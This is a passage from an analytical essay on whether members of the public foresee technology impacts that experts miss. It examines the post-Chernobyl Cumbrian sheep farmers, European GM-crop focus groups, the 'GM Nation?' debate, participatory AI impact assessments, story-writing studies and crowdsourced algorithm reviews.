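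So the farmers who suspected older contamination were right, although some farmers wrongly thought that none of it came from Chernobyl. When Wynne's team asked them to explain their doubts, many talked about the secrecy that followed the fire. At first the interviewers did not recognise this as an answer. The farmers were judging a claim about isotopes by the record of the institutions behind it. This method is fallible, but it led them to a very good question. They asked the ministry for caesium measurements from the fell tops before 1986. The ministry sent figures from after the accident, and then figures from the coastal strip. According to Nisbet, nobody had ever measured the nearby uplands.

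The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years. Nisbet, who worked on the problem in the 1990s, describes slowly improving relations. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them, and they came to trust local scientists who were open about uncertainty, though never the central government. In 1997, farmers, conservation bodies and officials considered the alternatives to testing every sheep before sale, such as clean feed or capsules of a chemical that reduces caesium uptake, and rejected most of them. The restrictions ended because experts changed their measure of risk from the amount of caesium in a kilogram of lamb to the radiation dose received by the people who ate the most lamb. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Local knowledge had made the controls more bearable, but it did not produce this calculation.

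### What people asked about genetically modified crops

Wynne was also a main author of a much larger study, *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001). With funding from the European Commission, the researchers held 55 focus-group sessions about genetically modified (GM) crops and food in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between September 1998 and October 1999. They also studied what people with a professional stake in the controversy, including regulators, companies and campaign groups, believed about the public.

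European rules required companies to get authorisation before testing GM organisms in fields or putting them on the market. Many officials and firms had hoped these rules would prevent public opposition. When opposition came anyway, they tended to blame it on ignorance of genetics, an unreasonable demand for zero risk, or sensational reporting. Marris and colleagues listed ten such beliefs and called them myths.

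The people in the focus groups knew little about genetics, but most of their concerns were not based on mistakes about it. They asked why anyone needed these crops, who would profit, and who had decided to develop them. They wanted to know whether regulators had the powers and money to stand up to large companies, how anyone would detect harm that took decades to appear, and who would be held responsible for it. Most took it for granted that science could not foresee everything, and they distrusted officials who implied that it could.

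The focus groups supported these doubts with everyday knowledge. They knew that bees fly from field to field and, from experience of work, that people rarely follow rules to the letter. Above all, they drew on the past behaviour of institutions, usually citing BSE, or "mad cow disease", which had killed people who ate infected beef. Officials saw BSE as an exceptional failure that had damaged trust, but the focus groups thought it showed how such institutions normally behave.

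Most of these are questions about control, which arguably don't belong on a list of impacts, but some bear directly on risk. If an assessor assumes that every grower will keep GM maize a set distance from the neighbours' fields, the accuracy of the estimate depends on whether growers do so, and people who have seen how colleagues treat safety rules know something about how likely that is. Labelling is another example. Many officials thought consumers wanted labels so that they could choose what to eat. Participants also wanted them so that, if a product turned out to be harmful, somebody could trace the harm to it and withdraw it.

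Marris and colleagues compared what people said with what officials and companies thought people said. This showed convincingly that officials misread the public, but not that they had missed an impact, because the study did not check the public's questions against the list of effects that regulators assessed before approving a crop. The farmers and the focus groups also aren't two independent confirmations of the discovery claim, since Wynne helped interpret both.

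The team recruited 11 groups in each country, chosen because they were likely to disagree, but heard much the same arguments in all of them. This was true even though GM food had been fiercely debated in some countries and hardly discussed in others. The similarity makes it less likely that people were repeating their national newspapers. It also suggests that the fiftieth session added little to the list of concerns. Some of the similarity may come from the protocols the researchers wrote for the discussions.

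Opposition to GM products had already affected policy and industry before the report explaining it appeared. The European Union had authorised no new GM products since April 1998, its environment ministers had established an informal moratorium in June 1999, and large food companies were removing GM ingredients from their products.

### "GM Nation?"

Britain tried the same thing through a public debate open to the whole country. An official advisory commission had recommended holding one before the government decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially, and ministers agreed in 2002. One of the organisers' stated objectives was to let the public frame the issues. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes the stages of the debate, which the researchers evaluated with official access but without payment from the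 organisers.

| Part of the process | Who took part | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory workshops, from November 2002 | Nine groups of 16 to 20 people | Organisers convened them, eight with people not already active on the issue |
| Open meetings, June and July 2003 | About 20,000 people | Anyone could attend |
| Questionnaire with 13 attitude questions | 36,553 responses | Anyone could fill it in |
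| Ten discussion groups that met twice | 77 people | Organisers recruited a demographic cross-section |
| Opinion survey just after the debate | 1,363 people | Evaluators commissioned a representative sample |

Fruitnet, a trade news service, reported that 86 percent of the people who filled in the questionnaire would not be happy to eat GM food, 84 percent thought GM farming interfered unacceptably with nature, and 93 percent thought too little was known about GM food. McCarthy reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the biotechnology industry's trade body claimed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 percent of the forms, and that the debate's chairman rejected the claim.

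*Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared these responses with the representative sample and found that they did not fully represent British opinion. In its summary, *GM Food*, the polling company Ipsos reports that 36 percent of the public opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither. More than half thought that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries. But 85 percent agreed that too little was known about the long-term effects of GM food on health, close to the 93 percent who said something similar in the open questionnaire.

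The people who came forward were a very poor guide to how many Britons opposed GM food, but a much better guide to at least one thing that Britons worried about. Self-selection ruins a vote but does less harm to an open call for impacts, where one person with a good point is enough. It can still do harm if whole groups stay away, because the call then misses what they know.

The 77 recruited people held views between these two poles. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they started with no fixed position and expressed more doubt than the people at the open meetings. They wanted to delay commercial growing, while just over half of the people at the open meetings wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. They were also more willing to see benefits, such as cheaper medicines. They had a fortnight between their two meetings to read about the subject and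 keep a diary. By the second meeting they were more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks, especially long-term effects on health.

The participants' worries grew as they learned, which officials who blame opposition on ignorance would not have predicted. But the organisers had no similar group that simply waited two weeks, so the change could have come from the reading, from the news that summer, or from participants knowing they would be asked again. The organisers first presented the 77 as a control group, and as evidence that the wider public did not have entirely different values from the activists. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. The organisers then put less weight on the comparison and more on how the group's views had developed.

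Rowe and colleagues judged the debate poor overall, although participants enjoyed the meetings and mostly thought them fair. The participants were unrepresentative and more negative than the public, the organisers had too little time and money, and the debate had only a minor influence on later policy. The organisers wrote down their objectives only after the evaluators pressed them. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* attributes the flaws partly to political pressure and partly to a lack of expertise in designing such an exercise.

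The eight preparatory workshops with uninvolved people came closest to open elicitation. Participants raised choice, information, uncertainty and trust, and the organisers used these themes to shape the rest of the debate. The government ran separate reviews of the science and the economics alongside the debate. To learn whether the public had seen something new, someone would have had to compare the workshop themes with those reviews. That was not the evaluators' job. Their main framework had nine criteria, including representativeness, transparency and influence on policy, and none of them concerned whether participants raised anything the experts had overlooked.

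### AI assessments that brought the public in

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposes the most detailed British procedure for assessing AI's impacts. It was designed for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned National Health Service (NHS) database of scans that companies and researchers could use to train and test AI. A team that wants the data first fills in a template about its system, the people it will affect, and what might go wrong. A data access committee screens the applications. The team then presents its scenarios of harm and benefit at a workshop, where participants question and judge them, and adds the results to the template. The committee decides whether to release the data, the completed assessment goes online, and the team revises it as the system changes.

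The committee can refuse the data, so people's objections could have consequences. But the procedure is poorly designed for discovering impacts, because participants begin with the developers' scenarios. The institute mentions only in brackets that they might uncover further impacts. Given what Johnson and Heidari found about templates, the scenarios would probably steer them. The organisers could easily avoid this by having participants write down the impacts they expect before they read the scenarios.

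Unlike the older cases, this design has developers fill in the template before the workshop and amend it afterwards, so anyone with both versions could see what the public had added. The NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes the assessment as being trialled for data such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database. There is no readily available account of which impacts patients raised first in that trial, or of what any developer changed as a result.

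The research institute Data & Society instead involves the people most exposed to a system in assessing it. Its *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, launched in May 2023, lists seven pilot projects. In one, community members tried to provoke failures in a chatbot meant for survivors of gender-based violence. In another, community organisations helped assess a city government's trial of object detection, software that recognises things in images. In others, residents assessed data centres and workers collected their own data on how algorithms set their pay.

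This is a sensible way to look for impacts that fall on a small group, but the lab's overview lists only the pilots' subjects, not what participants noticed before the researchers did or how a city or company responded. Some pilots also concern finished systems, so people are finding existing faults rather than foreseeing impacts.

Citizen workshops start before there is a system to test. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops with 8 and 6 members of the public, including students, priests, journalists and retired people. The participants completed stories about waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They built agents out of Lego, Play-Doh and office supplies, then described the good and bad effects these might have on a community. In a third workshop, 43 participants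 (officials, AI experts, people from industry and charity staff) placed the inventions on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and judged whether they would work.

The lay participants made 14 objects, each with its own story. Schneiders and colleagues do not list the impacts in those stories or name a system that anyone changed because of them. Their paper is about the difficulties of such work. They opened the lay workshops with an introduction to AI that included good and bad examples, and acknowledge that, as a team from a computer science department, they may have influenced participants through this introduction. They also note that each workshop had new participants, so the people who made the objects missed the experts' discussion of them. The questions for the experts were mainly about feasibility, resources and infrastructure, as well as opportunities and limits. Such questions are better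 suited to finding out which ideas someone could build than to following up a worry.

A project in Rotterdam has a better record of what residents said. Van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, spent about a year and a half in Lombardijen, a poor neighbourhood where crime had stayed stable while residents felt much less safe. They wanted to know what role AI and related technologies, such as camera surveillance, might play in public safety. They started by picking up litter, walking with neighbourhood watch groups and baking cakes for local events. They held workshops only later, with 12 and 18 participants, based on residents' own photographs of the area.

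The residents identified rubbish and greenery as key to whether they felt safe. An assessor who started from a list of AI harms could examine a smart camera for bias, privacy and errors without ever learning that it did nothing about the residents' problem. The residents had cast doubt on whether AI was relevant rather than found a new impact of it, much as the focus groups had done when they asked why anyone needed GM crops. A good framework would include the question of need, but someone would still have to ask the people who live there. At the project's last workshop, residents, researchers and city staff toured the neighbourhood and then thought up ways to deal with the rubbish and greenery, though thinking up remedies does not commit the city to any of them.

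None of these projects is documented as well as the bentonite trial, for which Wynne could report what the farmers predicted, what the scientists did, and what happened. The public may still have contributed a great deal to them. AI assessment is young, and organisers usually describe how they ran a workshop but seldom keep a dated list of who raised what. Without such records, these projects show that people can take part in assessing AI, but not whether their participation improves the assessment.

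### Consultation for show

Some critics suspect that the missing record is no accident. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). The term is modelled on "greenwashing", where a firm advertises environmental virtues it lacks. In participation washing, a company holds a workshop, takes people's time and ideas, and then cites the workshop as evidence that it behaved responsibly, without having to change the product.

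People who have been through a few consultations often suspect that the decision was made beforehand. Many participants in "GM Nation?" believed that the government had already made up its mind and that the debate was "only a camouflage", according to Enviweb's *British Public Says 'No' to GMO Crops*. The evaluators later found that the debate had minor influence, which is consistent with that suspicion but also with ministers having good reason to discount a count of self-selected opponents. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is right, which is a problem for honest organisers.

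Residents of Lombardijen complained about researchers whose studies they had taken part in but whose results they never saw. The team quotes the term "drive-by" research for this practice. Local contacts told the team that residents cared less about credit on a paper than about a free lunch, help with a task, or some influence on city policy. Van Iersel and colleagues also warn that academic studies can spread a bad reputation, as news coverage can. They mention another Dutch neighbourhood where a news search turned up headlines about rats the size of cats. Publishing a district's complaints as part of an impact assessment can therefore affect the district too.

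Defenders of participation mostly accept this criticism and disagree about how to address it. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025), who directs Data & Society's lab, distinguishes several traditions that now share the label. Young concedes that projects that improve a product with its users can feel extractive, because the users have little chance to question the product's purpose. Large forums built on random samples of the public, such as those that Meta ran with Stanford University, reach thousands of people but tend to produce abstract opinions and may drown out the people with most at stake. Young would therefore start with the people a system is most likely to harm, and argues that their input leads to specific changes that also protect everyone else.

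This could plausibly address the problem of vague results, but it is a weaker answer to the criticism that participation is only for show. A firm can ignore ten exposed workers as easily as a thousand random citizens, and Young's essay does not document a case in which such workers' input changed a system. Schneiders and colleagues recommend involving the same people from the first idea to the finished system. That would let participants see what became of their suggestions, but it would not oblige anyone to adopt them.

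The Ada Lovelace Institute's design comes closest to answering the charge, because a committee outside the development team can withhold something the team needs, though it could still approve every application. To settle the matter in a given case, one would check whether there was a list of what participants raised, whether someone with the power to act replied to each point, and whether there was enough time between the workshop and the decision for the reply to make a difference. The farmers' objection to the fences would have been on the list but would not have received such a reply.

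### How far a collection of cases can go

The bentonite trial is a well-documented case of lay people knowing something that experts needed, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that they never do. It cannot show how often they do, because cases like this are not chosen at random. Wynne's study is widely known partly because the scientists were so embarrassingly wrong.

The size of the distortion is easy to underestimate. Let $r$ be the share of all disputes in which the lay objection turns out to be right. Let $a$ be the chance that somebody writes up such a dispute, and $b$ the chance that somebody writes up one where the objection was wrong. Among the published cases, the share in which lay people were right is then

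$$\frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}.$$

Suppose that lay objectors are right in 5 percent of disputes, and that researchers write up half of those disputes but only one in a hundred of the others. Lay objectors would then be right in 72 percent of the published cases. A reader of the literature would conclude that they are usually right, even though in this example they are wrong 95 percent of the time. With different reporting rates, the published cases could look much the same even if lay objectors were right in most disputes.

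A similar selection happens inside each case. The farmers must have said many things about caesium, sheep and the ministry in 1986, and an author naturally reports the remarks that later events made interesting. Wynne is fairer than most, since he includes the theory that none of the fallout came from Chernobyl. But he doesn't count how many of the farmers' predictions were right and how many were wrong, and he didn't set out to. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, makes a related complaint about a book that seemed to take his study as its model. The book's interviews with local people took place after an environmental problem had already arisen, and the reviewer found it hardly surprising that those people distrusted experts.

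The GM studies suffer less from this, because the researchers and organisers planned them before they knew what people would say. Their own bias is that they were commissioned because the technology was already controversial, so they reveal little about technologies that nobody was arguing about, where an early warning would be most useful.

The cases also lack a comparison with experts' own answers, which is needed to show that lay people found something experts had missed. Ecologists said they had warned the government about peaty soil, so what looked like a failure of science may have been a failure to ask the right scientists. The farmers have a stronger claim about the fenced sheep, because they raised their objection before the trial and the scientists went ahead anyway.

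To measure how often the public sees impacts that experts miss, a researcher would have to choose cases before knowing their outcomes, collect the experts' and the public's predictions separately, and keep the wrong predictions as well as the right ones. In Cumbria, that would have meant recording every objection that farmers made to every official plan in the summer of 1986, including the objections that proved wrong.

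## Scenario-writing studies: what people foresee when they write stories

Online surveys make it fairly easy to ask people separately what they expect a technology to do and to keep every answer, right or wrong, with its date. Nobody kept such a full record of farmers' objections in 1986. Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos have run three of these surveys since 2023, asking for short stories instead of lists. They collected 119 stories about AI in the news, 106 about personal chatbots and 100 about legal disputes.

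### From a story to a list of impacts

In the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues first briefly told participants what chatbots can and cannot do. Each participant then wrote about 300 words of fiction on how personal chatbots might affect users or society five years in the future. The story needed a time and place, characters with motives, and events that led to an impact. The researchers asked for plausible, original stories that drew on the writer's own experience, and promised a $2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

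Participants then explained in at least 50 words why the impacts in their story mattered to them and how those impacts related to what they valued in society. One wrote that a résumé cannot define a person. A more accurate résumé-screening tool would not answer that objection, but an assessor who read only the story might not realise this.

Finally, the researchers code the stories into types of impact. The news study, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), includes a story about a man called Adam who recognises his own drawing, used and altered without his permission. The researchers filed it under copyright, within a broader theme of legal rights. Two of them first coded the same 30 stories independently and merged their categories. One then coded the rest, adding a category whenever a story didn't fit, and all three discussed the result.

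A story can show how a harm comes about, which a list usually can't. In some of the news stories, AI spreads false reports because a politician wants it to. In others, a journalist knows the tool is unreliable but uses it anyway for fear of losing work. An assessor could classify both as misinformation, but they need different remedies.

The drawback is that a story follows one chain of events. Participants in the chatbot study took 45 minutes on average, and someone who could have listed ten impacts may have included only two. In the discovery model, this lowers each person's chance of naming any given impact. None of the three studies had a comparison group that simply listed impacts, so they cannot show how much the story format helps or hinders. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment with such a group. Its 45 participants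 described the benefits and harms of an AI system either straight away, after reading stories, or after discussing stories with simulated experts. They did not write stories themselves, so the experiment does not show whether writing helps.

### Readers, writers and developers on AI in the news

In the news study, EU residents wrote stories about "risks or negative impacts" of generative AI for the news. After excluding off-topic and suspected machine-written stories, Kieslich and colleagues had 35 from ordinary news consumers, 41 from content creators and 43 from technology developers. Only the news consumers are clearly laypeople. The other two groups are loosely defined, since a marketing copywriter counted as a content creator and anyone employed in information technology counted as a developer. People in these two groups know the work that AI may change, but they are not specialists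 in its harms.

The researchers grouped the fifty impacts they found into ten themes: media quality, politics, labour, social cohesion, trustworthiness, well-being, autonomy, legal rights, security and education. Nearly every story involved some loss of media quality, such as errors, sensationalism or bias. Fake news and lost jobs were also very common in all three groups.

News consumers wrote more than the other groups about well-being, for example about people who became depressed after being harassed online with fake images. They also worried about no longer knowing which reports to trust. Content creators wrote in much more detail about the quality of journalism, and developers were more likely to mention technical problems and fixes.

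The researchers take these differences as support for asking varied groups. But they told each participant to choose a main character from their own group, a rule they added after people in a trial run struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. News consumers therefore wrote about the lives of news consumers partly because the task required it, and the study can't separate the effect of what people knew from the effect of the role they were assigned.

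The paper also marks which groups mentioned each of the fifty impacts. Adding up those marks gives a result that the researchers do not discuss:

| Group | Stories | Impacts mentioned, out of 50 | Impacts mentioned by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 |
| Content creators | 41 | 26 | 4 |

The lay group was the smallest but covered the most impacts, including eleven that 84 people with relevant jobs had not mentioned. This is good evidence that lay participants can add to what professionals say, though it has limits. One person's mention is enough to mark an impact for a whole group, and some of the eleven barely differ from other entries, as with "cybersecurity", which appears only under news consumers, and "hacking", which appears only under developers. The marks are also not entirely reliable, since the paper credits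 superficial writing only to news consumers but quotes a content creator who called AI's words "shallow". Finally, an impact that copywriters and programmers left out may still be on an expert list.

### Good for me, bad for everyone

The chatbot study is a better test of lay foresight because all 106 participants, who lived in the United States, wrote as potential users. They could describe good impacts as well as bad ones. The figures below are the shares of stories that contain each kind of impact, and one story could contain several.

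| | For individuals | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable impacts | 44.3% (47 stories) | 4.7% (5 stories) |
| Undesirable impacts | 37.7% (40 stories) | 24.5% (26 stories) |

The personal benefits ranged from faster work and easier learning to encouragement for people who were depressed or socially anxious. The personal harms included losing creativity or the ability to think critically, becoming isolated, and losing a job. Writers who looked beyond individuals mostly foresaw unemployment, misinformation and growing dependence on a few large companies. In one of the five hopeful stories about society, chatbots reduced income inequality, and in others they helped communities work together.

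A short story needs a main character, which could explain why impacts on society were rarer overall, but not why they were so much more often bad. Good and bad personal impacts were almost balanced, while stories with bad impacts on society outnumbered those with good ones by about five to one. Kieslich and colleagues reasonably conclude that people may want to use chatbots for their own benefit while expecting the technology to harm society. An assessor who asked only about risks would have missed the personal benefits that create this conflict.

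Some impacts appeared only once. One participant thought chatbots would lead people to abandon religion. Another expected isolated users to have fewer children, and a third expected chatbots to divide society further. The researchers value this "long tail" of rare answers and suggest following it up, for example by asking religious groups how chatbots might affect their practices.

That is sensible, because a survey of this size finds such answers largely by luck. If one person in 106 would think of religion, a second group of 106 would have a 37 percent chance of not mentioning it. For the same reason, an impact's absence from the stories is weak evidence that nobody would have noticed it.

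The researchers also tested 18 associations between participants' backgrounds and the impacts they foresaw. One was statistically significant: 59 percent of White participants described undesirable impacts, compared with 44 percent of the others. If the tests were independent and no real differences existed, at least one would still come out significant about 60 percent of the time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it does not yet show which kinds of diversity lead people to foresee different impacts.

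### Were the impacts new?

Both studies claim to go beyond earlier assessments. In the news study, Kieslich and colleagues say they found new impacts on media workers' livelihoods and on the moral choices they face. They contrast these findings with Weidinger and colleagues' list for language models and another list for image generators.

The claim about livelihoods is weak. Weidinger and colleagues had already included worse jobs and damage to creative economies. Solaiman and colleagues, whose framework the news study summarises, had a category called "labor and creativity" before participants wrote their stories. The moral choices are a stronger case. In one story, a journalist must decide whether to use an unreliable tool for his article or spend longer doing his own research. Expert lists usually lack that kind of detail. But a content creator wrote this story, so it supports asking people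 who do the work more than asking the public.

Some participants in the chatbot study wrote about what the researchers call "humanness". They asked which activities should remain human, or what happens to human connection when nobody can tell a person's words from a machine's. Kieslich and colleagues say this goes beyond earlier assessments, which mostly dealt with tangible and measurable risks.

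Some frameworks named this impact too broadly, but experts as a whole had not overlooked it. The MIT repository, compiled later in 2024 from existing documents, has a subdomain for the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". It covers the worry that machines will make human skill and creativity seem less valuable, though it fits the question about human connection less well.

The worry about religion is a more convincing gap, because neither Weidinger and colleagues' 21 risks nor the repository's 24 subdomains include a decline in religion. The falling birth rate is a partial gap, because the repository covers weakened social ties but not this possible consequence of them. An assessor could reasonably leave both out, since an impact isn't likely just because one person mentioned it, and not everyone would consider a decline in religion harmful.

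These comparisons cover only a few impacts. Kieslich and colleagues did not check the impacts from either study one by one against any framework, so they cannot say what share an expert list already contained. A proper comparison would also need coders to decide when two differently worded entries mean the same thing, preferably without knowing which entry came from the public.

Several expert frameworks include the environmental harms of AI, but none of the 119 news stories mentioned them. If even one writer in forty would have brought them up, the chance that all 119 stories would omit them would be only about 5 percent. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that expert assessments are still needed. They also point out that they had directed participants' attention to the news, where the electricity used by data centres is not an obvious topic. That is a fair defence of the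 participants, but an assessor who relied on the stories would still have missed the impact.

### Citizens and lawyers on the same question

In the third study, unlike the other two, ordinary citizens and people who work in law carried out the same task, so their stories can be compared. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) uses stories about how generative AI might affect legal disputes, collected in March and April 2025. Each group contributed 25 stories from the European Union and 25 from the United States.

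The researchers sorted the risks into five broad types. Counting each type at most once per story, professionals mentioned 51 risks and citizens 50. In the EU, professionals mentioned more risks than citizens (30 to 23), but in the US they mentioned fewer (21 to 27). With only 25 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers describe them only as trends. The results give no sign that lay people generally foresee more or fewer risks than professionals.

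The two groups did foresee somewhat different impacts. Twelve of the fifty professionals, but no citizens, described AI managing cases inside a law firm, for instance by assigning them to staff. Citizens, especially in the EU, wrote more about losing human contact in a dispute. Both results fit the argument that people know most about the part of a system they deal with themselves.

The most interesting impacts are specific. A citizen in the EU imagined a legal assistant trained on the internal documents of large Portuguese law firms. It therefore had better strategies for the kind of clients those firms served, and gave poorer people quicker decisions and less help. An assessor could classify this as bias, but might then test the tool for differences by sex or ethnicity and never compare rich and poor clients. A legal professional imagined a system for assigning cases that conceals another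 AI system's mistakes.

This time the researchers used the MIT repository to organise their results. Two of their five headings come from it. They describe the categories under the headings as "mainly original", but do not say how many the repository already covers. Several sound familiar, including bias, privacy, job loss and a lack of accountability. One of the others is energy costs, a kind of impact that was absent from the news stories.

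### From impacts to remedies

The news study also asked writers how to prevent the harm in their story, and whether it would help to require clear labels on content made with AI, as the draft AI Act proposed at the time. About 39 percent of news consumers thought this would be highly effective in their story, as did 44 percent of developers and 34 percent of content creators. Content creators were the most sceptical, with 29 percent expecting no effect, compared with 15 percent of news consumers. Doubters thought readers would ignore the labels, or people who spread fake news on purpose would not use them.

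*Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) examines how people would remedy AI's negative impacts. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 model write stories about ten of the fifty news impacts, because human writers tend to mix several impacts in one story. Forty people in the US read these stories and proposed remedies, each consisting of an action and somebody to carry it out. After the researchers merged similar ideas, 86 other people rated the remaining 228.

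The remedies that participants proposed most often were not always the most popular with raters. Participants assigned 27 percent of the remedies to the government, more than to any other actor, but the government was responsible for only 10 percent of the remedies that raters gave the highest priority. Raters preferred fact-checking by news publishers, and they put bans and strict limits on AI near the bottom.

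Only one person proposed that companies should need users' consent before using their data to train personalised AI. Raters gave the proposal an average agreement of 6.24 out of 7 and made it one of the top priorities for its type of impact. They approved of most ideas, with an average of 5.65, so the score is not extraordinary. Still, this is useful evidence for keeping rare answers, because many people thought the idea was good once they saw it.

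Popular remedies are not always workable, however. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), the four researchers, with expertise in law, policy, journalism and AI, judged the cost of some of these remedies. Any one of them could rule a remedy out as legally or technically impossible. They rejected 9 of the 31 remedies for political manipulation. One was government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news. Lay raters had given it 5.8 out of 7, but the researchers considered it a threat to press freedom. This is the reverse of the Cumbria case, where farmers saw what was wrong with the experts' remedies.

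The researchers also ruled out labels on AI-generated social media posts, because nobody can reliably identify all such posts. Other experts might have kept some of the rejected proposals, since the panel was a small one made up of the study's own authors, and a single veto was enough to reject a proposal.

Barnett and colleagues also needed to know how bad each impact was. In an earlier round, six or seven lay people had rated each of 234 machine-written stories for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. Their agreement averaged only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then recruited 109 more people to rate a smaller set of 18 stories, with about 36 people rating each story.

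Averages over that many people are steadier, but the disagreement is still a problem for anyone who says that experts rank an impact too low, because the public may have no single ranking to compare with the experts'. The researchers also tuned an AI model to predict the average ratings, so they could try out thousands of combinations of remedies. The model estimates how much better a story would seem to lay readers if its characters adopted the remedies, not how much harm the remedies would prevent.

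Nobody has to act on the impacts that participants describe or the remedies they propose. This is typical of the method. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers most often used scenarios to gather people's needs and values. Studies with this aim tended to rely on consultation, the least involved form of participation.

### What became of the impacts people foresaw

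It is too early to give a final verdict on the scenarios' accuracy. Participants wrote the news stories in August and September 2023 and set them in 2028, and the legal stories are set in 2030. The researchers also insist that scenarios describe plausible futures and are not predictions. But if people want to use them to warn about harms, it matters how often those harms occur.

In one of the 2023 news stories, the writer foresaw the general problem behind the European Union's 2026 ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. People in the story use an app called PhotoMorph to alter pictures of others. After victims around the world put pressure on the company, it offers to check users' identity so that they can alter only pictures of themselves. It is unclear from the published extract whether the altered pictures were sexual. Solaiman and colleagues had foreseen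 the same general problem a few months before the story.

Other stories describe things that had already happened. A citizen in the legal study wrote about an AI assistant that cites an invented legal source. Kieslich and colleagues note that New York lawyers had been in trouble for the same thing in June 2023, almost two years before the citizen wrote the story. The story did anticipate another case, involving a barrister, that made the news in October 2025, but anyone who had followed the earlier news could have written it.

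Successes like these are easy to find afterwards, especially among fifty impacts as broad as "mistrust" or "political consequences". A fair test would also count the predicted impacts that did not occur and the impacts that occurred but appeared in no story. It would need to define success, for instance by specifying how far trust in the media must fall before a story about its collapse counts as correct.

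In the news study, Kieslich and colleagues called for the stories to be validated and suggested that experts or members of the public rate their plausibility, severity and likelihood. Such ratings can help an assessor decide which warnings to look into first. But they are still opinions about the future, and raters will not correct blind spots they share with the writers.

Researchers could test the news stories in 2028. Before then, they could define what would count as each of the fifty impacts. In 2028, people who had never seen the stories could list what AI had done to the news. The researchers could test an expert framework from 2023 in the same way and see whether it or the stories had been more accurate.

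## Open-question studies: what many short answers add up to

Writing a story takes a participant a long time and usually produces a single chain of events. Writing a sentence or two is much quicker, so researchers can ask several people about each of hundreds of systems, or tens of thousands of people about AI in general. But they learn less about how each harm would happen, and they have far more answers to sort.

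### Five readers for each government algorithm

Algorithm Tips is a database that helps journalists find stories about algorithms used by US government bodies. Its operators paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to read a brief description of each algorithm. Five people per algorithm rated how far they agreed that it could "create negative impacts in society", and explained their rating. Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, reused the explanations to find out how well a crowd can foresee an algorithm's effects.

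The researchers first removed answers that gave no real reason, such as "it depends", which left 2,560 explanations of 745 algorithms. They used a topic model, a program that groups texts by their wording, to sort these into 53 clusters, which they then merged by hand into 21 topics. Nine of the topics are areas of society, such as the environment, education and infrastructure. Six are types of impact, such as efficiency and financial costs, and three are concerns about the algorithm itself: bias, harmful results and privacy. The other three record only whether the writer approved, disapproved or was neutral.

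Barnett and Diakopoulos measured what each extra person contributed by putting the explanations for each algorithm in random order ten times and averaging the number of topics found.

| People asked | Topics raised, on average | Added by the last person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

The second person therefore contributed about twice as much as the fifth. Barnett and Diakopoulos write in their discussion that five people find four times as much as one, but the multiple calculated from these averages is just under three.

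They also overstate the number of impacts. Approval, disapproval and neutrality are not impacts, and without them one person raises about two topics and five people raise six or seven. Many of the remaining topics only name the algorithm's field. One worker wrote that "nothing but good can come out of knowing the level of air pollution". That answer scored highly for "environment", although it describes no effect on the environment. In one of the random orderings, five people raised eight topics about an algorithm that estimated the economic effects of climate change. Two of these were approval and neutrality, and a third, the environment, was the algorithm's subject. The other five were financial costs, bias, efficiency, privacy and decision making, which is still a respectable result for five short answers.

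The gains had to shrink eventually because there were only 21 topics to raise. In a small set of algorithms with more than five explanations each, everything except the types of impact seemed to reach saturation at five people. But these categories are broad, and even the rarest topic, children, appeared in 0.9 percent of the explanations, or about 23 of them. A topic model groups recurring wording, so an idea that only one person had would probably end up inside a larger topic. Barnett and Diakopoulos acknowledge that the extra answers may have added volume more than diversity.

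The individual answers are more impressive than the totals. One algorithm picked factories for inspection, and some workers pointed out that if it led to unnecessary closures, employees could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer. Another algorithm identified areas of a community at high risk of fire, and a worker feared that firefighters would neglect the areas it had not flagged. An assessor could act on either warning, for example by checking how fire crews divide their time once the algorithm is in use. But in the results, the worry about firefighters appears only as one instance of "harmful results".

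The question's wording may also have limited the crowd's answers. It mentioned only negative impacts, and in 61 percent of the ratings people disagreed that there would be any, so many of them were explaining why they expected no harm. Barnett and Diakopoulos recommend explicitly asking people to list both positive and negative impacts.

### Half of an expert list

Barnett and Diakopoulos compared their topics with six ethical concerns about algorithms that Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues identified in a 2016 review. They matched three of the six concerns to their topics, two of them only loosely.

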